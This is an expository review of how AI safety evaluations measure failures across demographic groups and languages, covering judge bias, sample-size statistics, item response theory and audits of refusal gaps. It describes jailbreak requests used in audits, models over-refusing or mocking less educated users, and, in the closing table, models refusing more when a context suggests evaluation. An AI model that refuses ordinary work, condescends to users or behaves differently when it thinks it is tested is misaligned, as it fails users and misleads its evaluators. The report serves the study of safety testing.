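The evidence on dialect is older and less direct. The first hate-speech classifier that Sap and colleagues trained in 2019 correctly classified about 54% of harmless tweets in African American English and 91% of those in white-aligned English. Used as a judge on entirely harmless tweets, it would report unsafe rates of about 46% and 9%. Modern judges are very different systems, but *Dialect vs Demographics* cites research in which reward models, which score responses during training, were about 4% less accurate on texts in African American Language.

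Spelling and punctuation can also affect a judge. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) added typos and informal spelling to text and removed punctuation before asking four judges to assess it for bias. All four tended to find more bias in the altered text. The main explanation is that the changes made the judges see bias that wasn't there, but according to the paper, they might instead have exposed real bias that the judges had overlooked. The typos were also artificial. If the main explanation is right, a group whose members type informally could appear to receive more biased answers than it does.

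### Using models to stand in for raters

Human labels from every group are expensive, so some researchers ask a language model to rate responses as a member of a given group would. *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?* (Naseem, Kashyap and colleagues, 2026) introduces Demo-SafetyBench, which uses only models to study safety judgements across groups.

The dataset combines prompts from the DICES conversations with the raters' gender, race, age and education, and leaves out the chatbot's responses. A small Mistral model sorted the prompts into 14 kinds of harm, and a Llama model used demographic profiles to write more prompts for kinds with fewer than 100. Removing near-duplicates left 43,050 samples. The smaller of the two DICES sets has 350 conversations and originally had 123 raters, and 350 × 123 is exactly 43,050, so most samples are probably individual ratings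 of the same few hundred conversations and not distinct prompts. Three kinds of harm still had fewer than 100 samples (15 for animal abuse, 25 for privacy and 89 for terrorism).

GPT-4o, Gemma-7B and LLaMA-2-7B received each prompt with a demographic profile and rated the prompt's risk from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe). GPT-4o's average score was 0.36 with profiles aged 18 to 25 and 0.46 with profiles over 40. The difference by gender was smaller, with averages of 0.39 for women and 0.41 for men. Naseem and colleagues also report an intraclass correlation of 0.87 for GPT-4o, 0.69 for LLaMA and 0.55 for Gemma, and conclude that this kind of evaluation can be reliable and "demographically robust".

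The 0.87 doesn't support that conclusion. It is the share of variation in one model's scores that comes from differences between kinds of harm. A model that ignored the profiles and gave every terrorism prompt 0.9 and every privacy prompt 0.3 would get 1 on this measure. The three models agreed only moderately, with average rank correlations between 0.39 and 0.57.

Even perfect agreement between models would not show that they agree with people, because models learn from similar text and can make the same mistakes. Three models that rely on slurs to detect harm will all rate an insult without one as harmless, even if everyone in the insulted group considers it unsafe. Naseem and colleagues never compared the scores with human labels, although DICES contains them. Those labels, however, rate the chatbot's responses, which Demo-SafetyBench removed.

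The instructions are also ambiguous, because the model has to judge the safety of a query "under the given demographic context". It could take that context to describe the person asking, but in DICES it describes the person rating.

A small difference between profiles is not necessarily good either. If real groups judge safety differently, a model that simulates them accurately should produce different judgments for each group, yet Naseem and colleagues treat low sensitivity to demographics as desirable. Their sensitivity figure is also hard to interpret, because for GPT-4o it is 0.119 in the results table and 0.092 in the text, while the paper's formula applied to the published group averages would give less than 0.01.

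Evidence from other uses of language models is mixed. *Missing the Margins* (Sen, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 211 papers on whether models represent demographic groups, covering uses from medical advice to simulated surveys. It classed 29% of the papers as concluding that models do, 34% that they partly do and 32% that they don't, while the rest drew no conclusion. Of the favourable papers, 30% hadn't compared several demographic categories or the groups within one, 35% didn't specify which genders they had studied, and 47% didn't specify which races.

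Papers that defined no target population were the most likely to reach a favourable conclusion. Of these 75 papers, 45% did so, compared with 22% of the 54 that explicitly studied the United States. The lack of a defined population may not be the cause, because Sen and colleagues counted a successful attempt to reduce a model's bias as a favourable result, and papers reporting such attempts may have less reason to name a population. The review covers papers only up to the end of November 2024, so it provides little evidence about current models.

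Simulated raters could be tested directly and fairly cheaply. A tester could have a current model rate the full DICES conversations as, for example, a Black woman in a given age band, and compare its labels with those that Black women in that band gave. The test would need a separate result for each group, for the same reasons that a test of an ordinary automated judge does. It would also need conversations that weren't in the model's training data, which is difficult to ensure with a public dataset from 2023. Until a simulated rater passes such a test, it is safer to use it to pick out responses that people might disagree about, and then to ask people about those responses.

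## How many test items each group needs, and how to sample them

Even if a judge labelled every response correctly, a group's measured failure rate would still depend on which prompts were in the test. This sampling error shrinks as the number of prompts for that group grows, but a large test set can contain very few prompts for some groups.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose a model fails on a share $p$ of prompts and a tester runs $n$ independent ones. The chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound, the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

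$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With no failures in 3,000 prompts, the upper bound on the overall failure rate is 0.1%. If those prompts cover 30 groups with 100 each, the bound for each group is 3%. These bounds are consistent, because a model that failed on 3% of one group's prompts and on no others would have an overall failure rate of 0.1%, and there would be about a 1 in 20 chance of seeing no failures in all 3,000 prompts. Bounding every group's failure rate at 0.1% would take 90,000 prompts.

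Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a test with no failures should change a tester's mind. On 520 prompts, the size of the public test set AdvBench, a model that fails 0.5% of the time is about 14 times as likely to pass every prompt as one that fails 1% of the time. A model that fails 0.05% of the time is only 1.3 times as likely to do so as one that fails 0.1% of the time. Kaur concludes that current test sets are adequate for common harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

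Splitting the prompts among groups makes this worse. By Kaur's formula, finding no failures in 100,000 prompts can at least double the odds that the failure rate is half what the tester feared, provided the feared rate is above roughly 1 in 70,000. If the same prompts are divided equally among 30 groups, the feared rate in each group must be above about 1 in 2,400 for a result with no failures to have the same effect.

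### Comparing two groups

Telling two groups apart takes more prompts than bounding one. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be their true failure rates. To have an 80% chance (80% "power") of finding the difference statistically significant at the usual 5% level, a tester needs about this many prompts in each group:

$$n \approx 7.85 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

| True failure rates | Prompts needed per group |
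|---|---|
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 |
| 0.5% and 1% | 4,670 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 |
| 1% and 5% | 280 |
| 1% and 10% | 100 |

A test with 100 prompts per group can detect a tenfold difference but will usually miss a twofold one. Finding no significant difference on such a test is weak evidence that the groups are equally safe.

A tester can reduce these numbers by using the same prompts for both groups, as translated test sets do. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this kind of paired analysis for comparing two models, and the same formula works for two languages. If the scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference, so half as many prompts are enough. (Miller's own worked example puts the reduction at a third, which is an arithmetic slip.)

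### Near-duplicate prompts

All these calculations assume independent prompts. If a tester writes one scenario about buying a weapon and rephrases it five times, a model that refuses the first version will probably refuse the other four, which add little information. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, a formula by Leslie Kish that *GYROval* (2026) cites in discussing tests of language models:

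$$1 + \rho(\bar n - 1)$$

Here $\bar n$ is the average number of prompts per cluster of related ones, and $\rho$ is the correlation between results in the same cluster. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent prompts. Suppose a group's 100 prompts are 20 scenarios in five versions each, with a correlation of 0.5. The design effect is 3, so the prompts are equivalent to about 33 independent ones, and a result with no failures bounds the failure rate at 9% instead of 3%. The tester can't estimate $\rho$ from such a result, because every score is the same, and has to assume a value or take one from another test.

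Translations of one prompt also form a cluster. Miller examined MGSM, a mathematics test with 250 questions in ten languages, and found that accounting for clustering made the standard error of the average score 1.88 times as large. Its 2,500 items therefore give about as much precision as 700 independent ones. Translation makes comparisons between languages more precise but adds less to the precision of the overall average than the number of items suggests. Correcting for clusters also becomes unreliable when there are few of them. *GYROval* gives about 50 clusters as the usual minimum, and many groups in safety test sets have fewer distinct scenarios than that.

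Running the same prompt several times has a similar limit, because it doesn't show how the model handles other prompts. It does make the verdict on each prompt more reliable, since language models vary their answers. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority verdict of 20 answers for 92.5% of prompts, and that three answers per prompt raised the figure to 95%. In one of Miller's examples, four answers per question cut the variance of the average score by half, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds. Four times as many questions would cut it by three-quarters.

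### Small cells and unlucky groups

Some people are at risk because of a combination of traits, such as teenage girls who write in a less common language. Suppose a test uses 3,000 prompts sampled at random from deployment, where 1% of requests are in that language, 10% come from under-18s and half come from girls or women. If these traits are unrelated, the test will contain 1.5 prompts from such girls on average, and there is a 22% chance that it will contain none.

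Giving every cell the same number of prompts leaves too few in each once several traits are combined. Ten languages, four age bands and two genders make 80 cells with about 37 prompts each, and adding disability as a yes-or-no trait cuts that to about 19. Even if the model passes all 19, its true failure rate could be as high as 15%. Testers can't fill every cell, so it makes sense to choose in advance a few combinations where harm seems most likely and give those enough prompts.

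When a tester examines many groups, some will also look bad by chance. Suppose a model's true failure rate is 2% in each of 30 groups, and the tester samples 100 prompts from each. There is a 79% chance that the worst group will show a failure rate of 5% or more, and on average about four groups will show no failures. A report that highlighted the worst group would describe a disparity that doesn't exist.

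Statistical corrections reduce such false alarms. Holm's method compares the smallest of 30 p-values with 0.05/30, the next with 0.05/29 and so on, stopping at the first that is too large. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is more lenient and limits the expected share of reported differences that are false. *evalci* (2026) describes software that applies either correction to every comparison the tester runs, including those left out of the final report. Corrections require larger samples. At a threshold of 0.05/30, telling 1% from 2% takes about 4,700 prompts per group instead of 2,300. Testers can use fewer prompts by treating the first test as a screen and retesting the worst-looking groups on new prompts.

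A release rule that sets a minimum standard for every group can reject good models. If the rule allows no failures in any of 30 groups of 100 prompts, a model that fails on 0.1% of prompts in every group will pass only 5% of the time. Larger samples let the tester tolerate a few failures and still set a strict limit. The rule needs no correction for the number of groups to keep unsafe models out, because a model with a high failure rate in one group must still pass that group's test.

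### Stratified sampling and reweighting

In stratified sampling, the tester decides how many prompts each group will have and then samples at random within each group. This guarantees enough prompts for small groups, and the tester can still get the overall rate by weighting each group's rate by its share of deployment prompts.

In the earlier example, three languages make up 90%, 9.5% and 0.5% of requests. If a model fails on 1%, 4% and 10% of their prompts, respectively, its true overall failure rate is 1.33%. With equal numbers of prompts from each language, the raw average would be about 5%, and weighting each language by its share of requests would bring it back to 1.33%. The next table compares three ways to divide 1,000 prompts among the languages. It gives standard errors in percentage points, and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, though this approximation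 is poor for a language with only five prompts.

| Prompts in each language | Error in overall rate, after weighting | Error in smallest language's rate |
|---|---|---|
| 900 / 95 / 5 | 0.36 | 13.4 |
| 334 / 333 / 333 | 0.50 | 1.6 |
| 700 / 200 / 100 | 0.36 | 3.0 |

Using the same number of prompts for each language makes the smallest language's failure rate precise enough to use, but makes the overall rate less precise. The third design loses almost no precision on the overall rate, because it moves prompts from a language where failures are rare to languages where they are more common and the rates are harder to estimate. Testers don't know the failure rates in advance, but they can use results from an earlier model to decide how to split the prompts.

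Reweighting can't correct for a group with no prompts, because there is no failure rate to weight. If the tester leaves out the smallest language and rescales the other two weights, the estimate is 1.29%, very close to the true rate. This assumes that the missing group fails as often as the others do on average. Whatever that group's real rate, from 0% to 100%, the overall rate must be between 1.28% and 1.78%, so leaving the group out can't cause a large error in the overall estimate. But the test provides no information about the missing group.

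Groups with a handful of prompts are only slightly better off. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 papers on cheaper testing, notes that uneven weights make estimates less precise. If a group with five prompts makes up 10% of deployment, each prompt carries 2% of the total weight, so one unlucky failure adds two percentage points to the overall failure rate.

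### What benchmark designers do

Few designers sample this carefully. Of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, only 7.0% relied entirely on random sampling. Convenience sampling was the only method for 12.3% and one of several for another 27.0%, which makes about 39% in total, although the review's recommendations give the total as 27.0%. The most common approach, used in 55.2% of benchmarks, was targeted sampling, in which designers define a set of tasks and choose items from it. This can achieve good coverage, but nobody can reweight the items to match a population without knowing the probability that each was selected.

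Bean and colleagues found that only 16.0% of the benchmarks they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. They recommend that designers report the sample size, justify its statistical power and give an uncertainty estimate for every main score. Designers of safety tests should do the same for every group's score.

The review covers papers from leading conferences up to 2024, and only 8.1% of the benchmarks concerned alignment, the category closest to safety. On the 46 papers that two people assessed, reviewers disagreed fairly often, with agreement averaging 0.52 on a kappa-type scale. The percentages are therefore rough, but reviewer error alone is unlikely to explain the low figure for statistical testing.

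### The benchmark and the wider population of items

An uncertainty estimate depends on what the score is supposed to describe. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 800-3), distinguishes two quantities. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the exact questions in a benchmark, and generalized accuracy is its performance on all potential questions similar to those.

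If a model answers each of 200 safety test prompts 1,000 times, always failing on ten prompts and never on the rest, its failure rate on the test is 5%, with essentially no uncertainty. But another 200 prompts of the same kind might have included six or fourteen that it always fails, so the 95% interval for its failure rate across all prompts of this kind runs from about 2% to 8%. Safety certification needs this interval because users will write prompts that aren't in the test.

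Keller and colleagues estimate generalized accuracy with generalized linear mixed models, which separate a model's ability from the difficulty of each question. In a simple version, the probability $P_{mj}$ that model $m$ answers question $j$ correctly satisfies

$$\log\frac{P_{mj}}{1-P_{mj}} = \theta_m - d_j$$

where $\theta_m$ is the model's ability and $d_j$ is the question's difficulty. The difficulties follow a bell curve, whose width shows how much results would change with a new set of questions. Keller and colleagues tested the approach on 22 frontier models and three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. On a set of science questions, it gave scores similar to those from simple averaging but with narrower intervals. Some pairs of models differed significantly on the benchmark itself but not on the wider population of questions.

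The method also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, compares two reasoning tasks on which the models averaged about 83%. On one, the models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than others. On the other, they were less consistent on each question but differed less between questions. A safety tester has reason to add new prompts in the first case and to repeat existing ones in the second.

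Mixed models need more assumptions than averages do, though testers can check some of them. None of the three benchmarks measures safety. Conclusions from a mixed model also extend only to items like those in the test, so a test made of translated English prompts supports conclusions about other translated English prompts, but not about what Hausa speakers ask.

A tester might extend the method by treating groups, as well as questions, as draws from a bell curve. This would pull the estimate for a small group towards the average. It usually reduces error, but a group with five prompts would look nearly average even if the language model served it very badly. The tester should therefore publish the raw count of prompts and failures for each group alongside these estimates.

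### Short tests built from informative items

Testing 30 groups properly is expensive, so methods that promise the same score from fewer prompts are attractive. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, a study published by the UK AI Security Institute in August, applied methods from school examinations to eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items and up to 192 models. Item response theory adds a discrimination value $a_j$ to the idea of difficulty:

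$$P_{mj} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta_m - b_j)}}$$

$P_{mj}$ is the probability that model $m$ gives the response to item $j$ that the benchmark scores as a pass, and $b_j$ is the item's difficulty. A high $a_j$ means the item sharply separates models with ability just above that difficulty from those just below it. The information an item provides is $a_j^2 P_{mj}(1-P_{mj})$, which is greatest when the model is equally likely to pass or fail. An adaptive test estimates the model's ability, gives the model the most informative remaining item, updates the estimate and repeats.

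On three of the eight benchmarks (HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard), about ten adaptively chosen items estimated a model's full score with 18% to 34% less error than ten random items. Using so few items cuts the cost of running those benchmarks by 97% to 99%. The advantage over random selection shrinks quickly as more items are used, and with 50 items, random subsets did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. Ling and colleagues also report that random sampling can compete with more complex methods, and that no reduction is safe for every benchmark.

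Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did not check whether the chosen items preserve information about user or target groups. They probably don't, because the method selects items on which models differ, and the researchers removed any item on which all the models got the same result. If every model gave dangerous answers to Hausa prompts about self-harm, the method would discard those prompts, even though that failure would be the most important finding in the test.

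Ten items are also too few to cover many groups. If 2% of a benchmark's items concern a particular group, ten random items will include none of them 82% of the time. Even if all ten concerned that group and the model failed none, the failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Adaptive tests can estimate a full score from so few items only on the assumption that the new model's strengths and weaknesses follow the pattern of earlier models. A model with an unusual weakness in one language would break that assumption, and a short test might contain no item that exposed it.

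*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of items each model is tested on by between 80% and 99.9% across six safety benchmarks, while keeping the ranking of models close to the original. The 99.9% reduction is for AIR-Bench 2024, which has 5,694 items in 314 categories of risk. Each model is therefore tested on about six items, which leaves at least 308 categories untested. A correct ranking also doesn't show what share of responses were unsafe, overall or for any group.

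Even a single benchmark may measure too many things for one ability score to capture. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) analysed the results of 81 language models on HarmBench. A statistical model with separate abilities for direct requests, requests with added context and copyright requests predicted unseen results better than any with a single ability. They also used differential item functioning, which schools use to check whether an exam question is harder for one group of pupils than for equally able pupils in another. They treated the language models as the pupils and compared OpenAI's with Anthropic's. A check for differences between languages would have to treat each model in each language as a separate pupil, which is closer to the approach in the multilingual study of MultiJail.

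Item response theory could still help find weaknesses that affect one group. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models to be extremely cautious only in their weakest category of harm, and a statistic that detects unusual patterns of passes and failures flagged 90% of these runs. In principle, the same statistic could flag a model that did unexpectedly badly in one language. But the check used 196 items, or 100 in a shorter version, and it works only if the relevant items are still in the test.

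Short tests therefore suit frequent checks during development, which is the use Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend. They say that these efficiencies "do not extend the scope of the underlying benchmark" and that each new language would need its own calibration. For a release decision, a tester could set a quota of items for each group before choosing the most informative ones, and keep some items that all earlier models failed. The quotas would have to follow the calculations above, so most of the reduction in test length would be lost.

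### Sampling from real usage

Logs of real conversations can supply many more prompts than a team of writers can. OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation* reports that the company's replays of past ChatGPT traffic drew on about 1.3 million conversations. In a sample of that size, a language with 0.1% of the traffic would have about 1,300 conversations. If these were independent and the model failed in none of them, the upper bound on the failure rate for that language would be about 0.23%. A developer could also oversample small languages and reweight the results, because it knows how often each language appears in the logs.

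Privacy protections limit what developers can learn about groups from the logs. OpenAI removed account-linked identifiers and other identifying details before the analysis and published only aggregate results. Removing identifiers is right, but it can remove the information needed to compare age groups or regions. A developer could attach a broad label, such as an age band, before deleting the rest, although a label for a very small group might help to identify someone. The sample also omits people who refuse to share their data. They may ask about more sensitive subjects, and reweighting by language or age would not correct for that.

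Outside testers generally can't use these logs. OpenAI acknowledges that the most informative evidence about frontier models often depends on data available only to their developers. A developer could instead run an outside tester's analysis on its own servers and release only the number of prompts and failures in each group, but the tester would still have to trust the developer's sampling.

No log contains requests from people who don't use the product, just as lenders have no repayment records for people they turned away. If a chatbot works badly in Hausa, Hausa speakers may write in English or stop using it. Hausa's share of traffic will then be small partly because of the failures the tester wants to measure. A current user who has been refused three times when asking about medicines may also stop asking, so later logs will contain fewer of these questions than users have.

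Traffic shares can also change quickly when a developer enters a new country or adds a free version, and the overall failure rate may change even if the model doesn't. To prepare, a developer can set a minimum number of prompts for each language it plans to support, whatever its current share, and pay speakers who don't yet use the product to write them. People who have never used a chatbot may not know what they would ask one, so letting them use one in a small supervised trial would give better evidence than having them write prompts.

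## What audits of language models have found

How often a model refuses can depend on whom a request targets, who seems to be asking and what language the request is in. Some of these gaps in refusal rates recur across audits, while others disappear or reverse with a different model or set of prompts.

### Hateful requests about different groups

Most safety tests give a single score for all hate speech. In *Safety Is Not Universal*, Brito, Rios and colleagues (2026) built MiJaBench to find out whether that score hides differences between target groups. MiJaBench contains 43,961 requests for hateful content about 16 minority groups, each an attempt to get past a model's safeguards. It covers 13 groups in English and nine in Portuguese, with almost exactly 2,000 requests per group in each language.

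The team tested 14 models on all of them, which produced 615,454 responses. Twelve are open models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The other two are Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini. Three language models judged each response by majority vote. On 2,112 responses that people had also labelled, the vote matched the human label 91.3% of the time in English and 89.6% in Portuguese.

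The main measure is the defence rate, the share of hateful requests that a model safely declines. Brito and colleagues report that it varies "by up to 42%" within one model, depending on the target group. This must mean 42 percentage points, because relative differences can be larger. Qwen3-32B, for example, declined 31% of requests about Black people and 7% of those about people with mental disabilities, a relative drop of 77%.

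For each group that appears in both languages, the next table shows how many percentage points the defence rate was above or below the overall rate.

| Target group | English | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
| Black people | +12.3 | +4.9 |
| LGBTQIA+ people | +6.5 | +3.1 |
| Muslims | +4.9 | +2.1 |
| Jews | +1.2 | +4.4 |
| Indigenous people | −2.1 | −1.1 |
| Women | −3.4 | +0.5 |
| Disabled people | −8.1 | −4.1 |

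The order is similar in the two languages, though the gaps are smaller in Portuguese. Brito and colleagues think models have memorised protections for groups that feature heavily in American public debate. In English, the models protected Mexican people well and Chinese people poorly, although both groups are frequent targets of xenophobia. Their explanation is plausible, but the audit didn't examine any model's training data.

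The four types of attack were the same for every group, but the hateful statements behind the requests differed, so the paper's claim that the groups faced identical attacks also isn't quite true. The statements about disabled people may be subtler, and so harder for a model to recognise. Brito and colleagues resampled the prompts 1,000 times and found a margin of error of no more than about 2.5 points, which rules out an unlucky draw of prompts but not a systematic difference in difficulty. A paired test would settle the matter. The judges are another possible source of error, because the team reports their accuracy by language and not by target group.

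Defence rates depended more on the type of attack than on the target. In English, they averaged from about 7% against the most effective type of attack to 39% against the least effective. The absolute rates are therefore poor evidence of how often models produce hate speech in ordinary use.

### Larger models and retraining

Brito and colleagues conclude that larger models treat groups less evenly. The overall defence rate rose from 2% in the Qwen 3 model with 1.7 billion parameters to 16% in the one with 32 billion, and the standard deviation across groups rose from 0.4 to 6.2 percentage points. Part of that increase is unavoidable, since a model that declines only 2% of requests has little room for large gaps. But the standard deviation also grew relative to the overall rate, from about a fifth of it to about two-fifths.

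The larger Qwen model still protected every group, including disabled people, better than the smaller one, so a rule requiring equal rates would favour the less safe model. Model size did not reliably predict the results. Llama-3.2-1B, one of the smallest models in the audit, declined 36% of requests, compared with 28% for GPT-4o mini and 24% for Gemma-3-27B, and its spread of 5.9 points was slightly below that of Qwen3-32B.

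The team then retrained Llama-3.2-1B with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one response over another. They trained it to favour Gemini's refusals over its own harmful answers. When they left all requests about Native Americans out of the training data, the model's defence rate on those requests rose from 32% to 73%. When they instead left out the most effective type of attack, the rate on that type rose from 6% to 39%.

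This is good evidence that protection can carry over to a group that is missing from the training data. It is weaker evidence that the model is better overall, because MiJaBench contains no harmless requests. Nobody checked whether the retrained Llama also refuses ordinary questions about Native American history.

MiJaBench treats each group as uniform, so it can't show how models treat people who belong to two groups. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* examined combinations of groups in GPT-4o, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and Gemini 1.5. Refusal patterns for combined groups differed from those for each group separately, so a tester can't work out the refusal rate for Black women from the rates for Black people and for women.

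### Users who state who they are

*Dialect vs Demographics* compared how two mid-sized open models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, responded to different groups of users. Each model was asked to respond in one sentence to each of 2,219 unfinished sentences from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. There were six versions of the request. In three, the user introduced himself as a Black, white or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. In the other three, the user gave no personal details and wrote the instruction in African American English, Singlish (the colloquial English of Singapore) or standard English. The two models produced 26,628 responses in all.

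Qwen never refused, so all the refusal results come from Gemma. A manual check of 504 responses found that the keyword filter used to identify refusals had no false positives and missed very few refusals. Stating a Black identity raised the probability of a refusal by 7.5 percentage points compared with stating a white one, while stating a Singaporean identity lowered it by 1.8 points. The predicted refusal rate fell to nearly zero when the instruction was in dialect, which the paper calls a "dialect jailbreak".

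The published counts suggest a duller explanation. Almost 98% of the refusals were soft ones, in which Gemma didn't cite any policy but failed to complete the sentence, for example by asking the user to provide the full prompt. They were distributed like this:

| Version of the request | Soft refusals | Share of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Says he is Black | 630 | 28% |
| Says he is white or Singaporean (two versions) | 848 | 19% on average |
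| African American English, no introduction | 116 | 5% |
| Standard English, no introduction | 95 | 4% |
| Singlish, no introduction | 16 | 1% |

Standard English without an introduction led to slightly fewer soft refusals than African American English did. The dialect versions also had no introduction, so the large drop in soft refusals seems to come mainly from leaving it out. Only Singlish had clearly fewer refusals than its proper comparison.

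The penalty for stating a Black identity is better supported, since the introductions differ only in the stated group, but how much it matters is less clear. The prompts were unfinished sentences, so asking for the rest is clumsy but not absurd. Gemma refused outright on policy grounds only 38 times, most often (15 times) when the user was identified as white. The Wikipedia sentences were largely harmless, so the audit measured over-refusal and can't show whether dialect helps a harmful request succeed.

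*No for Some, Yes for Others* reports that newer families of models wrongly refuse less often than older ones, but that newer versions of Gemma wrongly refuse more often than earlier versions, so it is risky to generalise from Gemma.

The dialect was also artificial. The researchers refined the wording with help from a language model, checked it against linguistic descriptions, and applied it only to the instruction. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) cites evidence that artificial dialect understates the effects of real dialect, so it uses 17,479 tweets from a collection of African American English, each matched with a standard English version. All six open models in that audit preferred a standard English continuation even after text in African American English. The models also classified the sentiment of the two versions differently in 15% to 53% of pairs, depending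 on the model. Neither result concerns refusals, but a model that misreads a message's tone could also misjudge whether the message is dangerous.

### Less educated and less fluent users

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) reports an earlier experiment that examined both answer quality and refusals. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B received a short biography of the user before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions, 817 about common misconceptions and 1,000 from science exams.

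On the questions about misconceptions, all three models gave significantly fewer correct answers to users with little education and to non-native English speakers than when they were given no user biography. The drops were smaller on the science questions, and for GPT-4 they were not statistically significant. Accuracy fell most for users who were both less educated and non-native speakers.

Claude declined almost 11% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% of questions without a user biography. GPT-4 and Llama 3 did not refuse these users more often. GPT-4 declined 0.03% of their questions, compared with 0.19% without a biography, and Llama 3 declined 1.8%, compared with 1.95%. Claude used condescending or mocking language in 44% of its refusals to less educated users, sometimes imitating broken English. It declined to discuss anatomy and women's health, among other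 subjects, with less educated users from Iran or Russia, and refusals on these two subjects could do real harm.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely introduce themselves with a biography, and that the biographies they used, most of which a language model wrote, exaggerate stereotypes. But a chatbot with a memory feature could hold similar information about its users. The paper appeared at a major AI conference in 2026, but the models they tested date from 2024 or earlier.

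Later studies have examined related questions without repeating the experiment. *Dialect vs Demographics* builds on it directly but varies race and nationality instead of education or fluency. *Lost in Translation* (2026) varies the fluency of the prompt itself, which is closer to what a model would receive from a real user. The models it tested seldom copied mistakes from the prompt. Prompts with better content, organisation and vocabulary tended to get better-written responses, but prompts with better grammar and spelling did not. These results are reassuring about small language errors, but they don't show whether a current model would still give worse answers to a user who appears poorly educated.

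### A statistical model of failures in ten languages

Zhang and colleagues found a more complicated pattern than auditors' long-held expectation that models would be least safe in languages with few digital resources. They gave the 315 MultiJail prompts in ten languages to 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, mostly the smaller and cheaper ones. They tested each model at up to four levels of randomness in word choice, for a total of 61 configurations. They collected ten responses to each prompt in each language and configuration, or 1.9 million in all.

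To separate the possible causes of a failure, the team extended item response theory, the method from school examinations that other researchers have used to shorten safety tests. The probability that model $j$ responds safely to prompt $i$ in language $L$ is

$$P_{ijL} = \sigma\big(\alpha_i\,[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL})]\big)$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Four parameters do most of the work:

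- $\theta_j$ is the general safety of the model.
- $\beta_i$ is how hard the prompt is to handle safely in English.
- $\gamma_L$ is how much harder the language makes every prompt.
- $\tau_{iL}$ is any extra difficulty that this prompt has in this language.

Of the other two parameters, $\delta_{jL}$ allows a model to be unusually strong or weak in one language, and $\alpha_i$ is higher for prompts that more sharply separate safer models from less safe ones.

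A hypothetical model with $\theta = 2$ and no adjustment for language handles an English prompt with $\beta = 0$ and $\alpha = 1$ safely 88% of the time. In a language with $\gamma = 0.5$, the figure falls to 82%. If the prompt also has $\tau = 2$ in that language, perhaps because the translation garbled a reference, the figure falls to 38%. Someone who saw only the 38% might blame the language as a whole, although most of the drop is specific to that prompt.

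The fitted model can also make predictions for a language left out of the fitting. It put a random pair of safe and unsafe outcomes in the right order 87.5% of the time, whereas methods based on each language's past failure rate did no better than chance. The model's predictions could help a tester decide which prompts to translate first, but they can't replace the test.

### Models that fail more in English

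In 22 of the 61 configurations, the model was least safe in English. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Claude. GPT models were more often least safe in Swahili or Javanese, as expected from the older research.

The figure of 22 makes the pattern look broader than it is, because four settings of one model are not independent findings. With one setting per model, English was the worst language for six of the 16 models. DeepSeek also responded unsafely to only about 3% of prompts overall, so the reversal matters most for Grok, whose unsafe-response rate was 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali.

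A model that can't read Bengali will not follow harmful instructions in it, so Zhang and colleagues checked whether Grok had understood the prompts. Only 2.2% of its responses in Javanese, Swahili and Bengali showed that it had not. After they corrected for these responses, Grok was still at least 6 percentage points less safe in English than in any of the three languages.

Three earlier studies, from 2023 and 2024, found more failures in low-resource languages. Two of them introduced MultiJail and XSafety, the sets that Zhang and colleagues used. Newer models may explain part of the difference, but the choice of prompts also matters. On XSafety, 22 of 53 configurations were least safe in English, the same number as on MultiJail, but eight GPT configurations had replaced eight Grok ones. The reversal is therefore not limited to MultiJail, though whether a particular model shows it may depend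 on the prompt set.

In low-resource languages, some prompts were especially hard to handle safely. In Javanese, 44% of prompts were harder to handle safely than in English, even after accounting for the language's overall effect. The share was 34% in Swahili and between 17% and 27% in the other seven languages. Responses to repeats of the same prompt also varied more in low-resource languages. A model could therefore do respectably on average in Javanese and still fail badly on particular requests, and a test that used each prompt only once could easily miss those failures.

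Another audit, *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), found gaps in both directions between models of similar size. It measured refusals of harmful prompts in English and five Indian languages, in contexts that suggested either ordinary use or an evaluation. The table shows the results for English and Kannada.

| Model | Language | Refused, ordinary use | Refused, explicit evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
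| Gemma-3-27B | English | 71.9% | 87.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Kannada | 93.0% | 98.0% |
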